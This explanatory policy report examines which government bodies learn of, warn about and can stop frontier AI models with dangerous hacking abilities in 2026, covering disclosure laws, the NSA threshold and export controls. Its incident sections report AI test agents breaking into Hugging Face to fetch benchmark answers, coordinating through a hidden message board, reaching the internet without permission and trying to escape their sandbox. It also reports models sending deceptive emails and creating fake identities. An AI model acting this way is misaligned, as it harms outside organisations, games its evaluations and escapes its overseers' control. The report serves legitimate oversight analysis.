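# Which Government Authorities Act First When an AI Model Shows a Dangerous Cyber Capability

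## What counts as a dangerous cyber capability, and what governments can do about it

An AI model has a dangerous cyber capability if it can find and exploit software flaws well enough to make serious attacks much easier. The models that have this capability are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Several gained it in 2026, and no single law names the body that must respond when a model does. Responsibility is divided among authorities that include intelligence agencies, export-control officials, civilian cyber agencies, financial regulators, prosecutors and their counterparts abroad.

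### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner does not want. An exploit is a method, usually a piece of code, that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so no fix, called a patch, exists yet.

A patch protects only the machines that have installed it. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) traces much real-world harm to "N-days", flaws that are already public but that only some users have patched. The patch also helps attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Software makers and researchers therefore customarily wait 90 days before publishing the details of a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, according to the May 22 update of *Project Glasswing* (2026) by the AI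 developer Anthropic. That schedule is based on the assumption that attackers also need time to write an exploit. In a test by Anthropic, its Claude Mythos model took 31 minutes to write one for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the first model of this family, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, and said at the time that it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that company staff had used the model over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

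Anthropic was more worried about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the model could turn flaws into the components of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The target was easier to attack than an ordinary browser because the testers had left out the sandbox and other layers of defence, and almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic discloses both facts in the system card, the technical document that accompanies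 a new model, and adds that Mythos Preview kept its lead when the testers removed those two bugs.

Carlini and colleagues report two other findings that matter more to a government than the exploit count. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a serious exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. Nobody had trained the model to write exploits; the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Any developer that improves a model's coding may therefore also improve its ability to hack, whether or not it intends to.

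People disagree about whether officials should have anticipated these capabilities. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that the new models followed a long trend and should not have surprised anyone. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, which six large AI developers support. His evidence concerns general software engineering and the discovery of flaws, and it supports his claim well in those areas, but the claim is weaker for attack skill. The British government's testers estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened that to 4.7 months in February. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later exceeded even the faster rate, as The Decoder reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Officials could therefore have foreseen that attack skill would improve,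 but not when it would reach this level.

Anthropic responded to its discovery with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave the model to defenders first. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access at the launch, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By May 22 they and Anthropic had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Repairs were much slower, and open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. This was partly because most of the 90-day periods were still running, but some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up.

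### How testers measure the capability

Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. A capture-the-flag challenge isolates one skill. The tester hides a token, the "flag", in a vulnerable system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, on which the model has to chain dozens of steps as a real intruder would.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, tested Mythos Preview on both flag challenges and simulated networks, called ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. On a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step takeover of a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed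 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a range that imitates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the result is little evidence of its skill against industrial equipment. Neither range had defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a foothold.

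Seven months later, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported stronger results. The institute's staff had built Zero Energy, a company network with no deliberately planted way in, whose design had passed a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. It also cautions that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nonetheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. It is still uncertain how such a model would fare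 against an alert defender, and how much of its skill the public can access.

Tests also become less useful over time. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a standard public set, on every try. Once models score that high, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Published solutions may also leak into a model's training data and inflate its score.

### What crossing a threshold means

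A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the policies of the Forum's members and finds that they converge on two dangers: a model that lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out an attack from start to finish by itself. Several firms set the threshold at "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, which leaves a good deal to judgement because nobody has agreed how much help that is. The Forum advises weighing many tests together, because one result will rarely settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

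OpenAI's policy has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, judged that GPT-6 Astra met this standard. Expert testers had seen it find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chain them into working attacks. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen its protections, and it released the model on September 3.

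So a model can cross the highest threshold and still go on sale. A company can also withhold a model when its own policy doesn't require it to. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in 2026, according to a footnote in the Anthropic system card about its voluntary risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. An official who watched only for formal declarations would have had no signal about Mythos Preview. For Astra, the same official would have had a public hint in August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level, and a firm statement two days before release.

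### Why the form of release matters

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model. A government's remaining options depend mostly on who holds them.

Before a model is released, only the developer's staff and invited testers can use it. The public faces little risk of misuse unless somebody steals the weights, but accidents can still affect outsiders. In 2026, OpenAI agents running a cyber test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its frontier training for two weeks.

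With hosted access, customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers. The developer can then vet customers, monitor their use, and cut them off. It can also add safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Anthropic used this approach in June, when it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a Fable user asked for something risky, the system passed the request to a weaker model. This arrangement is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its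 predecessor, leaving filters and monitoring to catch the requests it didn't refuse.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them. Meserole warned Congress that a rival could train its own model on a stronger model's answers, copying the ability without the safeguards, and then publish the weights. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 at the earliest), and warned that these developers could release them without protections against misuse.

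### Six things a government can do

| Action | What it involves | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Find out | Officials obtain a developer's test results or test the model themselves | Easy, for attackers as well |
| Warn | Officials tell software makers, operators, regulated firms or allies what to expect | Still works, with less time to spare |
| Repair | Software makers write patches and operators install them, with an agency coordinating or ordering the work | Still works, and becomes the main defence |
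| Restrict access | Officials limit who may use the model, for example to vetted defenders | Fails against copies already downloaded |
| Stop the model | Officials make the developer suspend or withdraw it | Fails against copies already downloaded |
| Prosecute | Prosecutors charge people who use the model to break the law | Still works, after the harm |

A stop order is any binding government order that makes a developer suspend or restrict a model, which includes both the fourth and fifth rows. Stop orders work well for hosted models because one company controls every copy. Warning and repair depend much less on how a model is released, but they require thousands of software makers and operators to act. The Glasswing figures show how slowly they can do so, even when the developer cooperates and no attacker is known to have the same tool.

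"Acting first" can mean being the first to know of a danger, to warn about it or to compel a response, and a different body may do each. Anthropic was the first to know of the danger from the Mythos models and the first to warn the public, six weeks after it began using an early version internally. The US government compelled a response in June, when it used export-control law to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A testing institute may learn of a danger early but have no power to order anything, and an agency that can legally act fast may be among the last to hear of it.

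Three problems recur when authorities respond. The first is a gap, where no authority has the power needed and only new law can provide it. The second is an overlap, where several authorities have the power, so a developer may receive conflicting orders or each authority may wait for another to act. The third is a coordination failure, where the power exists but officials use it too late, without the information they need, or in ways that conflict.

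US agencies failed to coordinate in the spring. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A month later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and federal agencies soon sought access to it. Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, argues that the designation helped keep the government uninformed, because a developer can hardly brief officials candidly while they class it with foreign adversaries. That probably overstates how little the two sides communicated, since Anthropic said in April that it had been in ongoing discussions with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. Even so, one part of the government was shunning a supplier whose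 product other parts urgently wanted.

### Main events of 2026

- February: OpenAI deploys the first model that it treats as High in cyber capability.
- February 24: Anthropic puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview into internal use.
- March: Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk.
- April 7: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- Early May: the White House floats pre-release vetting of frontier models and retreats within 48 hours, as Bailey recounts; the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's model-testing body, signs agreements with Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.
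- May 22: Anthropic reports more than ten thousand serious flaws found through Glasswing.
- June 2: a US order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence agency, designate "covered frontier models" for their advanced cyber capabilities.
- June 2: Anthropic extends Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users, as Axios reports.
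- June: the US government orders the suspension of all access to both models.
- August: OpenAI says that it cannot rule out a Critical rating for Astra.
- September 3: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical model, with a summary of the risks in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).
- October 6: Anthropic opens three tiers of cyber access to qualifying security professionals.
- November 5: OpenAI introduces a model for finding and fixing exploitable flaws in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.
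- December 1: the AI Security Institute publishes its Zero Energy results.

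## How governments find out, and who decides that a threshold is crossed

No federal statute requires an AI developer to tell the US government that a model has become dangerously good at hacking. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed such a duty in June 2026. His office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country had lacked any clear, formal way to learn that something had gone wrong. Officials rely instead on voluntary testing, what developers tell them, reports from outsiders, and state laws written mainly for accidents. The NSA director decides whether a model crosses the federal threshold, using tests that the public cannot see.

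### What developers and outsiders tell officials

CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, such as the three it signed in May. This testing means officials don't have to take a developer's word for what a model can do, but it covers only the developers that agree to it. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported on June 24 that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models for government review, while Meta, one of the largest developers in America, had not yet agreed to do so despite pressure from the White House.

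A developer can also tell officials what it has found. This can be the fastest route, because the developer sees the test results first. OpenAI briefed the government on GPT-5.6's capabilities before launching the model on June 26, according to a company statement quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But the developer chooses when to tell officials. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and officials may have heard about the model at any point in those weeks.

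Outsiders sometimes raise the alarm, as Amazon did with its report on Fable 5. Victims of an attack can go to the police. Employees can also speak up, and California law forbids frontier developers from punishing employees who tell a federal authority or the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. None of them needs the developer's permission. Outside companies and victims usually learn of a danger only after a release or an attack, but employees may know much earlier.

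### State deadlines cover accidents

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

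- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour that a test was designed to elicit does not count.

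A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for example through a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The 15-day rule applies only after an incident, so it does not require a developer to report finding that its model can break into well-defended networks.

Officials might also learn of a dangerous capability through other parts of the law. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A quarterly schedule is slow for this purpose, since the six weeks between Anthropic's first internal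 use of Mythos Preview and its public announcement could fit between two summaries.

Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, California officials may pass an incident report to the federal government but do not have to. Federal authorities may therefore not learn of an incident reported to the state.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories with a shorter deadline. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the act, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. The limit for imminent danger is again 24 hours. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to the events of 2026.

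Both states require large developers to define their own capability thresholds and publish how they assess them, but neither sets a threshold itself. The company that built a model therefore decides whether the model has crossed one.

### The proposed federal duty

Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would make the capability itself reportable. A developer would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing or reasonably believing that a covered model could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or critical infrastructure, at a level that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Developers would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone else's action prevented the harm.

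The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders within 48 hours of any report that showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The Secretary could also fine a developer up to $2 million for each day of a violation. To encourage honest reporting, the bill would stop governments from using a report to regulate or punish the developer that sent it, though they could still use the information to respond to a danger. The bill does not give Commerce the power to suspend a model, so the department would need to rely on another law to do that. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to decide which models and developers the duty covers.

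| Rule | Normal deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report | Does a capability alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of an incident | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| H.R. 9477, a bill | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Secretary of Commerce | Yes |

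### How late the news came in 2026

A deadline that starts at discovery does little if the developer is slow to notice. The Hugging Face breach is the best example. In July, OpenAI was running an internal test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI (2026), its agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the test's answers and broke in to get them. They had reached the internet through a zero-day in Artifactory, which stored software packages for the test environment.

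- May 7: OpenAI is testing an unreleased model internally. Company researchers later traced the origins of the breach to this date, Fortune (2026) reported.
- Late May: an OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission.
- June 27: a monitoring tool flags suspicious activity, which responders trace to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decide that the test need not stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts.
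- About July 9: an agent tries to break out of its test environment.
- July 11 to 13: agents are inside Hugging Face's systems, by the dates that its co-founder Thomas Wolf gave in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Fortune puts the entry on July 9.
- July 16: Hugging Face discloses the attack and says that it has told law enforcement.
- July 20: OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, informs Hugging Face and begins containment, according to OpenAI's technical report.
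- July 21: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity. Two people told Reuters that the company understood its role only after reading Hugging Face's post of July 16, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI said the Reuters reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them when asked. The length of the delay is less disputed, since OpenAI itself reported that its discovery came about a week after the breach, as Fortune (2026) noted in August.

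The federal government first heard of the breach from the victim, Hugging Face, which alerted the FBI before OpenAI noticed anything, according to Reuters' sources. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* shows that Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. The FBI could investigate an intrusion, but it had no evident way of knowing that an American company's unreleased model was behind it. By July 21 at the latest, officials could have learned the source from OpenAI's statement, which did not mention any notice to a government agency.

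Stricter deadlines would have changed little if they had run from July 20. Seventy-two hours would have ended on July 23, seven days on July 27 and fifteen days on August 4, all after OpenAI had gone public. If they had run from the June 27 alert, a 72-hour or seven-day deadline would have passed before the agents tried to break out, and California's fifteen days would have ended on July 12, in the middle of the intrusion. But these deadlines would have applied only if the alert was reportable. It probably was not under the state laws, since nobody had died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, although the secret message board might have counted as deceiving the developer. Moran's bill would fit better because it covers attempts to gain unauthorised access. It exempts some behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, and OpenAI might have relied on that exemption until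 the agents left the test.

Other incidents came out more slowly. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) by Information Age. None of the American reporting rules would have required OpenAI to warn the Australian government, since they name only American recipients.

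Three other developers disclosed break-ins during tests. Anthropic announced its first cases on July 30 and a fourth by September 9. Meta followed in the first week of August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, had given Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access. The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service and made unauthorised changes there. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. For officials, these announcements are a poor substitute for prompt notice, because companies choose when to make them.

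Government testing can itself cause incidents. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber evaluations in July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards, but its researchers did not fully understand why the models acted against real targets. The institute observed the behaviour directly and began building real-time monitoring to catch future cases earlier.

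### A 24-hour rule tied to a "national security case"

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Alejandro Ortega (2025), of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research, proposed rules that would have made developers report more, and sooner. He drew on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. He suggested that before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer should write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose a threat to national security. In one part of the case, the developer might argue that the system cannot help certain kinds of attacker carry out certain kinds of cyberattack.

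An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, investigate with extensive access to the system, and require all relevant developers to strengthen their security and safety procedures.

This handles surprises better than the state laws do. The developer would have to report a new test result or jailbreak that weakened a claim, even if it hurt nobody. Officials would not have to agree in advance on a general threshold, because the developer's own claims would serve as one. But a developer who makes vague claims will rarely find that an event contradicts them, so somebody would have to check the cases before release.

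Ortega limited the proposal to publicly deployed systems, but noted that developers could in principle write cases for internal use too. The proposal would not have covered Mythos Preview in the spring, because Anthropic did not release that model to the public. It would have applied awkwardly to the Hugging Face breach, which involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Even if OpenAI had owed notice for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 24-hour deadline starting on July 20 would have ended on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly. A notice requirement would more likely have helped with the German wiki, because employees had reportedly known for weeks. Extending the duty to internal systems would probably have mattered more in 2026 than cutting the deadline from three days to one.

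### The NSA's classified threshold

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, although some accounts date it to May 21. Apart from its measures for repairing exposed systems, the main operative part is section 3, which sets up a federal process for judging a model's cyber capability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build it. They had to consult the Commerce Department and several White House offices. The process works as follows:

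1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, meaning standard tests with secret contents, to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They share results with developers "as appropriate".
2. The NSA director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
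3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before any public release. If the order had existed in the spring and Anthropic had taken part, officials could have had Mythos Preview from about March 8, a month before the Glasswing partners did. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role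 to NSA* quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who called the change "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases.

The order moves the judgement from civilian testers to an intelligence agency. It does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent department helps to shape the process, but the NSA director does not have to consult it about the threshold. The NSA knows a great deal about real attacks, and developers cannot as easily train their models on secret tests. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

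Developers may not be able to check it either. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complained in a post on X carried by Breaking Defense that a company can decline the programme but cannot decline the label. He is right about the text, but the label has limited direct effect because it does not oblige a developer to hand over the model, delay it or add safeguards. The NSA can obtain a model for testing if it is already on sale, but depends on the developer for an unreleased one. That may explain why a top NSA official said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, as reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

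### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this two days later without details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On August 4 the White House met with those three, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room for the briefing on the framework.

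Its contents are known only through people familiar with the discussions. Nolan reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, and that the officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. A mix of officials would then review it in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Even the developer's own employees might have limited access during the review, which would directly restrict internal use. The state laws instead require large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks for managing the risks of internal use, and to send the state periodic summaries of those risks.

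If developers submit a model only when it is nearly finished, the review may come too late to prevent harm. Developers may use a capable model internally for weeks before then, as Anthropic did, and the Hugging Face agents did their damage during testing. Open-weight models also appear to fall outside the framework. This spares smaller developers a review, but it also excludes the Chinese models that worry U.S. officials and that no American authority could recall.

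The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and had not done so by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner asked which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A separate accord, also voluntary, followed at the end of September. In it, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised Trump stronger internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

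### Whether a developer can refuse

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. Critics on both left and right say that developers need permission anyway. The left-leaning Center for American Progress, in Conner's analysis, calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on June 26, before the framework existed.

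Their best evidence is the launch of GPT-5.6. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. In late July OpenAI was again seeking government approval, this time for the release of its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

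OpenAI, a large developer, accepted a delay it did not want, but this does not show what would have happened if it had refused. Companies may have their own reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts or worry about misuse. A developer that refused and launched anyway would be a better test. Still, the government had just forced a competitor's models offline, and that probably played some part in OpenAI's decision.

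Section 3(c) also gives a developer little protection. It restricts only what officials may read into section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority the departments have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order without contradicting its text, provided that export-control law gave it the power.

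## Export control as a way to stop a model

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad or disclose to foreigners. They began with physical goods and now also cover software and technical knowledge. The US Commerce Department can use them to stop an AI model within hours, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Lawyers doubt that the department had this power, because customers of a hosted model never receive the model.

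### How a company comes to need a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

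Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items anywhere in the world, with some exclusions. Coverage alone does not mean that an exporter needs a licence. When an exporter does need one, it is usually because the item is on the Commerce Control List, which groups sensitive items under code numbers. An exporter may also need a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or for what purpose.

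In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added certain model weights to the list as entry 4E091. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, and BIS never enforced it. But the entry formally stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce acted against Anthropic, although commentators at the time described it as gone.

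Changing the list normally requires a published rule, often with a period for public comment. BIS can avoid that delay with an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The letter takes effect at once and can be confidential. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Violating an order under the act is a federal offence. The company can apply for a licence, but it has to stop exporting while it waits. The letter can therefore work as a stop order if what the company is doing counts as an export.

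### The two provisions in the June letter

Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on June 16. The letter cited a regulation about foreign military intelligence and a statute about emerging technology, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

The regulation is 15 C.F.R. § 744.22. It dates from a January 2021 rule, BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, which added licence requirements to keep American items from certain foreign military-intelligence bodies. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* gives the current text, which has four important parts:

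- Nobody may knowingly export an item covered by the EAR for a "military-intelligence end use" or to a "military-intelligence end user" without a licence. The countries concerned are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea.
- An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. An end use is work on certain military items, such as developing, operating or repairing them, in support of one of these organisations.
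- BIS may inform a company individually that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that the item will be used in this way or diverted to such a user.
- BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

The regulation is an awkward basis for a worldwide order because it concerns the military-intelligence services of particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. The Harvard essay adds that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could answer that a narrower order would be easy to evade, since a GRU officer can open an account from any country under a false name. That is a reasonable argument about diversion, but it is hard to describe every use by every foreigner as a "specific" export. On June 18, four House members, two from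 each party, asked Commerce for the factual basis of its finding (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The statute is 50 U.S.C. § 4817, part of the 2018 act. The U.S. Code sets out a sequence:

1. Under subsection (a), the president leads a process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must include a period for public notice and comment.
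2. Under subsection (b)(1), Commerce sets controls on the technologies identified in this way. It may use interim controls, for example by telling a particular company that it needs a licence.
3. Under subsection (b)(2), Commerce may coordinate with Defense, State and other agencies to set the level of control. It must take into account the potential users and uses, and which countries already face export restrictions. With some exceptions, it must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo.

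The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and notice process before it acted. They attributed that process to subsection (b)(2), but it is in subsection (a). This matters because interim controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Read literally, a letter can replace the regulation that would normally follow identification, but not the identification itself. Commerce might reply that an interim control is of little use if it has to wait for public comment. The wording favours the House members, but Commerce does not need § 4817 if § 744.22 alone can support the letter.

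### What has to be true for a prompt to be an export

Both provisions share a limit, which is that they reach only exports and related transfers. For the letter to stop a foreign customer from using a hosted model, three things must be true:

1. The customer obtains an item that the EAR cover.
2. Supplying that item to the customer counts as an export.
3. BIS has validly required a licence for that export.

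The dispute is mostly about the first two. A model stored in the United States easily counts as an item under the EAR, but it is not obvious that a customer obtains the model.

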